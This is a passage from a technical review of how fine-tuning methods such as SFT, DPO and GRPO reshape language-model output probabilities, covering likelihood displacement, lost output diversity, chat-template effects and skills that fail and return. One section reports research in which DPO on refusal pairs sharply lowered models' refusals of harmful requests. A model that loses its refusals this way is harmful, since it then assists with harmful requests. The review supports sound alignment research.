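| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | −3.72 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | −5.89 |

Plain DPO lowered the rejected answers slightly less than answers unrelated to the training, so it did not suppress them when measured by their odds against unrelated answers. It lowered nearly everything except the model's favourite tokens, which gained 5.85. Gate-DPO lowered the rejected answers far less in absolute terms, but their odds against unrelated answers fell by a factor of about 360, so its smaller margin includes much more targeted suppression. The comparison is rough because the two sets of answers may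 differ in length.

The gate multiplies the rejected term by σ(50(s − 0.10)), where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The multiplier is 0.99 at s = 0.20 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. The gate therefore removes most of the push where squeezing should be worst, so the improvement supports squeezing as the explanation. But Mouiche and Bahi note that the gate also slows the decline of the factor 1 − a, which prolongs the upward push on the preferred answer, so the improvement could be partly due to that.

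Evidence on extended SFT is mixed. In Ren's experiment, the extended model was slightly worse before DPO, winning 47% of comparisons against the ordinary pipeline. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs, extended SFT reduced the damage to unrelated answers but did not help the preferred ones.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the effect without directly weakening the loss term for rejected answers. The method computes each gradient at slightly altered weights, which discourages movement in directions where the loss curves sharply. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of preferred answers, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and kept the most probable answers from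 becoming more so.

A remedy like gating, under another name, also helps models that take images as well as text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the rejected answer's term when the model already gives that answer a low average log-probability. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, plain DPO scored below SFT on MMMU, a test of questions about images (71.1 against 71.8), while the corrected version scored 74.6. The paper's recipe also changes the SFT stage, but in its ablations most of the gain came from the weighting. These are task scores, so they are only indirect evidence that squeezing caused plain DPO's lower score.

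### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as when the preferred answers' log-probability falls while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To simplify the problem, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, after SFT on the preferred tokens.

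| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; also "Yes" |

These are the largest falls in probability during training, averaged over ten prompts. The largest was benign. The catastrophic falls came from pairs with similar meanings, where the probability often moved to tokens that meant the opposite.

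Softmax competition alone can't produce these falls in the preferred token's probability. The two tokens compete at one position, and if their logits could change independently, training would always raise the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues trace the falls to the LM head, which holds a vector for each token and computes the token's logit as the inner product of that vector with the model's hidden vector for the context. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the hidden vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and the subtraction cancels whatever those vectors have in common.

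An invented example with two coordinates shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The difference "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Adding it to the hidden vector, with the token vectors held fixed, changes the logits by 0, −2 and +2. Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 become 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen more than sevenfold, as the loss requires, but the logit of "No" hasn't changed and much of its probability has moved to "Yes".

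For longer answers, the similarity of the contexts also matters. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors along each answer, giving H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one, and define a similarity score, CHES, as H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖². They ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The probability of the preferred answers rose when scores were low and fell further as scores increased. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict these falls.

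The most serious case was a drop in refusals of harmful requests. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to such requests, then used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two compliant answers, also caused the drop.

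Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so the filter discards most of the data. With a different set of answers, written by various models and labelled by people, DPO raised the preferred refusals without filtering.

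### When the model supplies the worse answers

Squeezing should be weak when the rejected answers are sampled from the current model, because such answers are usually likely ones. At a single position, every downward step raises token i's logit by ηpᵢ, and also lowers it by η if token i was the one drawn. The model draws token i with probability pᵢ, so the average change is exactly zero. The same holds for whole answers if the factor 1 − a is similar across pairs, as it is when β is small. This helps explain the theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO with good preferred answers and freshly sampled rejected ones behaves like SFT on the preferred answers. *3D-Properties* (2024) compared four combinations of fresh and external answers and found DPO most stable and most effective when both answers came from the current model.

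Razin and colleagues also sampled their refusal pairs from the models, but did so before training. As DPO lowers the probability of a fixed set of answers, they stop being typical of what the model produces. Sampling new answers during training would address that, but two refusals would still be just as similar to each other.

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes several new solutions to each question, a program marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO is a common version of this method. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models only by making wrong solutions less likely. Qwen3-4B trained this way reached 94.0% on the MATH test set, compared with 93.9% with GRPO. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy of the predictions,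 a measure of how widely they spread, stayed close to the original model's. Training only on correct solutions quickly narrowed the predictions, and with more than eight attempts per problem, the resulting model solved fewer problems than the original.

So downward training doesn't have to make a model's output collapse. One reason, besides fresh sampling, is that Zhu and colleagues write the loss using each token's probability, where DPO uses the logarithm. The push on a wrong token then shrinks in proportion to its probability, which would make the step in the four-token table a hundred times smaller.

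*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked the most likely tokens at each position and found that training on wrong solutions alone slowed the concentration of probability on the top token but didn't stop it. Some squeezing remains because the sampled token isn't always the top one, and pushing down a lower-ranked token still raises the top token most. The paper's correction strengthens the penalty only when the wrong token is the top one, and spreads the reward for correct solutions over several likely tokens. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to squeezing a plateau under GRPO in the share of competition problems that a model solves within 128 attempts. Zhu and colleagues' results make it doubtful that squeezing is the main cause, since rewarding correct solutions narrows the output even when wrong ones aren't penalized.

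Wrong solutions that resemble correct ones are a harder problem. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models a single GRPO update on each question, resetting the weights between questions. For some questions, the correct solutions barely gained probability or lost it. Ignoring the wrong solutions often made the gain several times larger. In the worst-affected questions, the wrong solutions were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format, so making them less likely also made the steps they shared with correct solutions less likely. But dropping all wrong solutions reduced average performance by 1.3% on Qwen-Math-1.5B. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the individual tokens that most harmed the correct solutions, which improved scores on mathematics tests in models of 0.5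 to 3 billion parameters.

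## Text in other formats and styles

A base model writes many kinds of text that an assistant would not. It may answer a question with three more questions, or continue it as a forum thread, a news report or a short story. Fine-tuning data contains little text in these formats, and it usually gives one answer to a prompt that has many good ones. Researchers have studied what happens to these formats and the other answers in two main ways. They compare the models token by token before and after tuning, or sample many answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ.

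### Looking up the tuned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model answer a question by choosing its most likely token at each position. They then gave the base model the same question and the answer up to each position, and checked where the aligned model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. They call a position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

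In a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Two other model pairs, tuned with SFT alone, also had few shifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and warnings. In an answer about chihuahuas, the breed's name and size were at unshifted positions.

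The shifts were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model, and the gap kept narrowing, partly because the base model was by then continuing an answer that the aligned model had begun. Given the words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model completed the answer fluently, so it could already write the continuation but rarely produced the opening itself. Lin and colleagues also gave untuned models a prompt containing three example answers in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, strong base models given this prompt matched or beat some tuned ones.

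In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for models trained on synthetic reasoning problems with SFT or GRPO.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The SFT row measures the effect of one further round of training, not the whole change from base model to assistant, because the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used here already answered questions before that round. It therefore measures something different from the 2023 result, although the two look similar.

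GRPO's smaller shift may be partly due to its learning rate, which was a fifth of SFT's according to the published settings, though both runs processed about 190,000 answers. Another possible cause is that GRPO trained the model on its own samples, which consist mostly of tokens it already ranked highly, while the SFT answers came from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues interpret the shifted words as a sign that SFT taught the phrasing of the data ("requested", "allowed") and GRPO taught the reasoning itself ("count", "sum"), but the evidence for the claim about GRPO is one position in 500.

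An unshifted share of 78.9% still means that the starting model would not have picked about one token in five. If those tokens were spread evenly through an answer, the two models' most likely answers would diverge within about five tokens.

The larger problem is that the method follows only the tokens the tuned model picks. Suppose the base model gives three good next words probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the tuned model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The first word ranks first in both models, so the position counts as unshifted, although the other two words' combined probability fell from 60% to 2%. A model could therefore score 100% unshifted after losing nearly all its variety. Sampling answers from the base model and looking up their tokens in the tuned one would show more of what was lost.

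### Where variety falls during training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety directly. They used Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The Think branch writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its SFT data was about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. The Instruct branch answers directly and was trained on a wider range of sources. A third branch, RL-Zero, was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO.

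The diversity measure uses 16 sampled answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. After any reasoning is removed, a separate model turns each answer into a vector. Diversity is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, averaged over all pairs, so 16 versions of the same answer score near 0. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
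|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The 38% loss for Instruct reflects more than one round of SFT. That branch starts from the Think model after its SFT, and its own SFT then recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. So SFT can also make answers more varied, presumably when its data is varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data determines when diversity falls and how sharply. That is plausible, but the two branches also differ in their starting point and in whether they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The recovery also doesn't show that the lost variety was still stored in the model, because it took about 2.2 million examples, and a relearning test would need to use far fewer.

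RL-Zero's 93% is consistent with the small shifts after GRPO in *The Imitation Game*. But RL-Zero also learned less. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can also have larger effects. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

Whether variety falls depends on how it is measured. Think's stories are more similar in meaning than the base model's but more varied in wording. The score for meaning falls from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score that counts distinct word sequences rises from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the meaning score fell by 78%, but according to a classifier, Think's answers still contradicted one another nearly as much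 as the base model's did. Those contradictions may reflect a real range of opinions or just inconsistency.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. The share of the fall in diversity that remained was 83% for instructions with checkable rules about format, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% for two sets of short programming problems. In the last set, nearly all the lost diversity had come from programs that didn't work.

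These scores cannot separate suppressed answers from unboosted ones, because they describe samples rather than the log-probabilities of fixed texts. Some suppression is likely, because a base model's varied answers, like the one Ren and Sutherland tracked, consist largely of the tokens SFT pushes down hardest. One could check this by scoring the base model's samples under each Olmo checkpoint and subtracting the score of an unrelated reference text.

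Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the narrowing depends on the format of the answer. They ran the Think models with an empty reasoning section already in place, so that the models answered at once. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their own scores for summaries are inconsistent with this.

| Task | Base model | Think, with reasoning | Think, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
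| Summaries of forum posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested values | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |

With reasoning off, most of the lost diversity returned on forum posts. Some of that diversity probably comes from bad summaries, since the quality of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries dropped by 48%. For mathematics and contested values, the narrowing remained without reasoning, though reasoning is only one part of the format.

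### Removing the chat template

Chat models receive each message inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where a turn begins and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The same markers surround every SFT example. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether these markers make the models' answers less varied. They prompted five tuned models with the full template and with the bare instruction, keeping each model's weights the same.

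Models gave more varied answers when the instruction was given without the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the diversity of short story endings from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones helped only a little, and even using the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept diversity below that of the instruction alone. With the template, the model's predictions were more concentrated from early in the answer. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the predictions before a token is drawn, increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking for creativity inside the template made news topics more varied, barely helped with stories, and made book recommendations less varied.

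A bare prompt could raise the score because a tuned model without its usual markers may stray from the task, and sixteen off-task answers will differ from one another. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, once with the template and once without it, on the same kind of data, to see whether a different format would preserve variety. On AlpacaEval, where a reward model picked the best of several samples, the model tuned with the template won more often when its prompts also used the template, which gives some support to the concern about off-task answers. The table gives some of the other results.

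| Measure | Base model | Tuned and prompted with template | Same weights, bare prompt | Tuned and prompted without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of stories | not given | 0.425 | 0.551 | 0.526 |
| Diversity of answers to factual questions | not given | 0.499 | 0.667 | 0.716 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% | 43.6% |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
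| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 8.5% |

The middle two columns come from the same set of weights. Without the chat template, the tuned model loses its gains in mathematics and instruction-following, recovers the points it had lost on factual questions, and scores almost the same as the base model on these three benchmarks. Most of what SFT changed here took effect only when the template's markers were present, so much of the variety missing under the template was still available without it. How much of the base model's variety survives is less clear, because the diversity scores don't include the base model.

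The last column is harder to explain. This model was trained on ordinary instructions and tested with prompts in the same form. It kept high diversity and had the best scores in mathematics and instruction-following. If the training answers alone had caused the narrowing, its stories should have been as uniform as those in the second column. One possible explanation involves the similarity factor K from Ren and Sutherland's formula. When every training answer follows the same markers, the contexts are more alike than they would be without markers, and updates from different examples add up at the point where an answer begins. Yun and colleagues didn't measure this, and the pattern has exceptions. In the same experiment, travel and book recommendations were more varied with the template than with a bare prompt.

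### Small constraints on style

Keeping the template but forbidding one feature of the usual style can also show what SFT left out. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 questions, such as how gradient descent works, and added one of eight constraints, such as banning commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o then compared the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side and scored how thoroughly each covered the topic. The constraints lowered the scores of seven instruction-tuned models by 17% to 48%. The study also tested the base versions of three of these models.

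| Model | Base, without and with constraint | Change | Tuned, without and with constraint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.01, 5.33 | −11% | 8.28, 6.84 | −17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.36, 5.88 | −8% | 8.89, 6.59 | −26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.82, 6.23 | +7% | 8.97, 4.66 | −48% |

The loss was real and did not just reflect a judge's preference for longer answers. Ten human raters found drops of similar size, and on a subset of the questions, the constrained answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones.

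Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility. The Qwen results strongly support this, but Mistral's base and chat models dropped by similar amounts, and the base models had lower scores to begin with, so they had less room to fall. The constrained Mistral and Llama chat models still scored above their base versions, so the constraint removed part of what tuning had added, whereas the constrained Qwen chat model scored below its base version. These comparisons are rough because the judge scored each pair separately.

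The tuned models could still write long answers under the constraints. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to meet the constraint, Llama kept 96% of the original length instead of 49%, Mistral 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen 59% instead of 13%. These figures, from ten questions and two constraints, rule out erasure of this ability in Llama and Mistral. Qwen's comma-free rewrites kept only 40% of the length, so Qwen may also have some trouble with the style itself.

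Much of the damage seems to happen in the opening. An instruction to skip opening phrases such as "Certainly!" restricts only the first few words, yet it cut Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113 and their thoroughness by 40%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that the opening phrase triggers the long, structured answer the model learned in tuning. More simply, the model may take the instruction as a request to be brief, which is how many people would mean it. The paper's other evidence doesn't decide between these explanations. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt could predict answer length in tuned models but not in base models. But the prompts included constrained and unconstrained versions, so a probe that only detected the constraint would predict length well in any model whose answers shrink under it.

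Fine-tuning most likely leaves the long, comma-free answer unboosted, because SFT data seldom contains such answers but has many long answers in the usual style and some short plain ones. Active suppression is also possible. Researchers could test for it by scoring the two-step rewrite and the short answer after the same constrained prompt, in both the base and the tuned model. If tuning lowered the odds of the rewrite relative to the short answer, comparing both with a third, unrelated text would show whether tuning made the rewrite less likely or the short answer more likely.

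### Losses that spare plausible alternatives

Ordinary SFT pushes hardest where the model found the training token unlikely, and that is also where it takes most from the model's preferred alternatives. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of losses that changes this:

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

Here p is the probability of the training token. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes the usual −log p, and at α = 1 it is 1 − p. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by p^α, so the target's logit rises by ηp^α(1 − p) and every other token's logit falls by ηp^α times that token's own probability. In the invented four-token example from the start of this report, with the target at 0.20 and α = 1, one step of size 1 changes each logit a fifth as much as it would under −log p.

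| Token | Before | After a step on −log p | After a step on 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.20 | 0.456 | 0.242 |
| First rival | 0.50 | 0.311 | 0.466 |
| Second rival | 0.29 | 0.222 | 0.282 |
| Rare token | 0.01 | 0.0102 | 0.0103 |

When the target token already has a probability of 0.90, the two losses differ by only a tenth. The new loss therefore mostly refines predictions to which the model already gives moderate probability, and ignores training tokens to which it gives low probability. Whether that helps depends on how good the model's existing predictions are.

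| Task and model | Average probability of training tokens before SFT | Score before | −log p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

In mathematics the gain is large, but skipping training tokens with a probability below 0.2 did about as well (38.2 for the same model). On the puzzles, the model gave the right tokens almost no probability, so the new loss provided almost no training signal and the model learned nothing useful. A later version of the work by Li and colleagues extends the tests to 27 benchmarks in seven domains, with the same overall pattern.

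These are gains in accuracy, and the formula suggests that variety may not improve too. Suppose 60% of the training answers to some prompt continue with one word and 40% with another that is equally good. The usual loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average of the 1 − p loss is 1 − 0.6p₁ − 0.4p₂, which is lowest when the first word has all the probability. So although this loss does little to lower the probabilities of competing words in a single step, it can still eliminate the less common of two good answers by the end of training.

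Changing the target avoids this. Xie and colleagues write the gradient as the prediction minus a target distribution, which allows targets that give the alternatives some probability. One could give the example token 80% of the probability and divide the other 20% among all tokens in proportion to their probabilities under a frozen copy of the starting model. In the four-token example, the target distribution is then 0.84, 0.10, 0.058 and 0.002. If training reaches it, all three rivals have become five times less likely, but they are unboosted rather than suppressed, because their odds against one another and against every outside token are the same as at the start. A real network would only approximate this because its logits can't move independently.

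### Text left out of the loss

Developers usually compute the SFT loss on the assistant's tokens alone. The user's messages are part of the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The loss has no term at those positions, so softmax competition with a training answer can't lower a user message's probability. That probability can still change, because the model uses the same weights at every position. Scoring held-out user messages before and after SFT would measure the change, with plain text of the same length as a reference.

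Adding other text to the fine-tuning data doesn't automatically restore variety in the answers. In one run, Yun and colleagues made a third of the training data plain text without a template, like the text base models learn from. The diversity of stories the model wrote under the template rose only from 0.425 to 0.434.

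## Skills that fail after fine-tuning and return

Fine-tuning on everyday chat can make a model much worse at mathematics, even when the chat contains none. In experiments published in May 2026, researchers used SFT to train each student model on a teacher model's answers to the general requests in Alpaca, a public dataset. They trained with LoRA and then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

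| Benchmark | What the student has to write | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: instructions with checkable rules | A text that follows the rules | Mostly held |
| MMLU: multiple-choice knowledge questions | One token | Mostly held |
| MATH-500: competition mathematics | A worked solution | Fell sharply for some students |
| Olympiad problems | A long worked solution | Fell sharply for some students |

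How much scores fell depended heavily on which student learned from which teacher. Within MATH-500, they fell most on the harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference, so the students had not simply copied bad mathematics.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar split when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar exam questions. Most of the loss was on tests where the model writes out its answer, this time including IFEval, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. They suggest testing the same ability in both formats, which could help show whether knowledge is lost or only harder to bring out.

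### A weak teacher or surprising data

Imitating a worse teacher does not fully explain the student's loss. Qwen students also got worse when they trained on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A line fitted across all teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. Weaker teachers tended to cause larger losses, but most of that trend came from the Llama models, and without them the correlation was only 0.39.

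*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) separates the effect of a teacher's strength from that of its similarity to the student. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that showed a trait, such as concern for animals. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote them to make the reasoning more explicit. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when trained on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own. Similarity therefore seems to matter more than strength. However, the student's own rewrites taught the trait less strongly than GPT-4.1's, so they may have done less harm partly because they changed the model less.

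The May 2026 experiments gave little support to another explanation, that text improbable under the student model causes large, erratic changes to its weights. Perplexity measures this improbability as *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token. The perplexity of the teacher's answers correlated only weakly with the loss of skills. Training on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher did much less damage than training on its chat answers, although the lists had higher perplexity.

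The number test rules out surprise alone as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a related measure, the KL divergence from teacher to student. The logarithm of perplexity is, on average, the sum of this divergence and the teacher's own randomness. Suppose teacher and student both choose evenly among 1,000 numbers, each a single token. The perplexity is 1,000, but the KL divergence is zero and the examples push the student in different directions that cancel out. If the teacher always writes a word to which the student gives a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is only 10, but every example pushes the student in the same direction. The number test is therefore compatible with the finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task.

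### Noise and the two-mode test

Training might also act like random noise in the weights, which would harm the student in every context. To test this, the researchers labelled half of the training examples "mode A" in the system prompt and gave them the student's own answers. The other half had the label "mode B" and the teacher's answers. After training, they tested the student under each label. Noise should have lowered its scores under both labels, because the weights were the same, but they fell only under mode B.

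With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the Qwen students showed the same separation, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes. Its teacher was Llama-8B, and the researchers suggest that the two models' answers may be too similar to tell apart, though that wouldn't explain why the separation failed only under full fine-tuning. Another weakness of the design is that the mode A examples trained the student to keep answering in its usual way, which could have repaired some damage in that mode as it occurred. The test shows that the loss can be confined to one context, but ordinary training on the teacher's answers doesn't include these examples.

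Some evidence that noise contributes to these failures comes from a different kind of fine-tuning. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned two small models on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks, then split the change in each weight matrix into simple components of different strengths. Random noise produces many weak components, so they deleted every component below a cutoff (for a square matrix, about 2.9 times the median strength). Without further training, this restored 81% of the accuracy lost on other benchmarks and kept 97% of the accuracy on the trained task.

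That result supports the noise explanation less than it seems to. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones restored 76% without trying to identify noise, so most of the benefit may come from making the weight change smaller. But the filter kept more of the incidental gains on other benchmarks, 73% versus 56% for averaging, which suggests it selects something useful. Both methods need the original weights, so neither shows that the fine-tuned model alone still stores the lost skill.

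### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The write-up of the May 2026 experiments favours a fourth explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning but reasons badly in it. Style here means habits such as the order of steps, the checks along the way, and the formatting. Qwen models, for example, wrote their mathematics in LaTeX until they were trained on Llama-8B's chat answers. Reinforcement learning had trained them to solve problems in their own style, so they had little practice in any other. This would explain why accuracy fell on long solutions but not on one-token answers.

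Three further tests support this, though none is decisive:

- Qwen3 models can answer with or without a separate reasoning section. Students that trained on the teacher's answers without reasoning, and then reasoned at test time, lost less.
- Some students trained with ten of the teacher's answers already in the prompt, which the researchers removed for testing. The idea is that the student need not adopt the style permanently if the prompt already calls for it. This helped Qwen-235B and DeepSeek, but did less for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Putting Qwen-30B's answers in the prompt instead never helped.
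- Students that trained on their own answers written in pirate speech lost little except on IFEval. Unfamiliar wording is therefore not enough to do the damage, and the harmful part of a style must lie deeper, perhaps in how it breaks up a problem.

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) manipulated style directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on solutions to programming problems, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. In the method they proposed, the teacher wrote the parts of the reasoning that solve the problem, and the student wrote the connecting phrases ("Okay, let's see") and the final answer.

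| Who wrote the training solutions | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 | 18.8 | 76.7 |
| Teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 | 76.9 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.3 | 14.2 | 72.0 |
| Both, divided by function | 36.7 | 25.4 | 80.4 |

The first two benchmarks test programming, and the third tests competition mathematics. The last row supports the style explanation, because the teacher's problem-solving helped once the student supplied the connecting text. The third row is harder to explain, because the student wrote everything and still got worse. A student that has already seen the answer may leave out the search needed to solve the problem. Training on the teacher's solutions left AIME 2024 unchanged, whereas chat training damaged mathematics. This may be because a style learned from general chat spreads to other subjects more than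 one learned from programming problems, which may stay tied to programming.

A student might also become good at a new style with practice. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that during SFT on long worked reasoning, performance in other domains first fell, then recovered and passed the starting model's. But when Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine passes, their teacher-only student remained worse at programming.

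### Bringing the skill back

If the student has only adopted a bad style, a light push back toward its old style should restore its scores. The May 2026 experiments tested four ways of doing this.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Brief SFT on chat answers the student wrote before the damage | Usually restored performance quickly; after full fine-tuning, Qwen recovered completely but Llama-70B only partly |
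| Starting the reply with text from the undamaged student | Improved a damaged Qwen student much faster than the same text improved Llama models |
| Up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem | Narrowed the gap between damaged and original Qwen-30B without closing it |
| Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems, using GRPO | Often helped, but not consistently |

The repeated-sampling result is the least informative, because extra attempts also give a weak model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. The mixed results of reinforcement learning fit the fact that GRPO can only reward solutions the model samples, so it works poorly if the model has almost stopped writing in its old style.

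De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar recovery in Qwen3-32B. Training it on about 10,000 answers written by Claude Opus lowered its GPQA accuracy from 0.70 to 0.48. In a separate run, later training on the model's own answers to general prompts brought accuracy to 0.71. Mixing about 3,000 such answers into the original training prevented most of the loss, leaving accuracy at 0.69. Answers by Claude Sonnet to the same prompts did not have this effect, so the benefit came from using the model's own answers and not just from extra training on general prompts.

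Part of the drop in GPQA accuracy came from unfinished answers. After full fine-tuning on the Opus answers, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of questions, compared with 98% before. Allowing longer replies would not have helped much, because when the model did answer, it did so early. It was also less accurate than the original model on the questions it finished, so part of the drop came from worse reasoning.

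In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that text from another model's training data can worsen forgetting even when it is added to prevent it. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language, and mixed in general text of this kind. When they used the ordinary SFT loss on the added text, the model forgot more than it did without the text. Penalizing the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. The text was equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the harm came from training the model to produce it.

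### Recovery or relearning

A few chat answers are unlikely to teach olympiad mathematics from scratch, which counts against the possibility that the student recovered quickly by relearning the skill. Two of the tests also involved no retraining after the damage. In one, the student solved problems under mode A with the same weights that failed under mode B. The other started a reply with the student's old text, which changes no weights.

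The retraining result on its own is less conclusive. The recovery answers came from the undamaged student, and training a model to imitate its earlier self may move its weights back toward their earlier values and change more than its style. It would help to compare this with a model that never had the skill, for instance by training Llama-8B on the same Qwen answers and measuring how much its mathematics improved. The supplied text is a separate problem because it may contain part of the solution. Llama models gained less from the same text, but that may be because they are worse at completing a solution that starts well.

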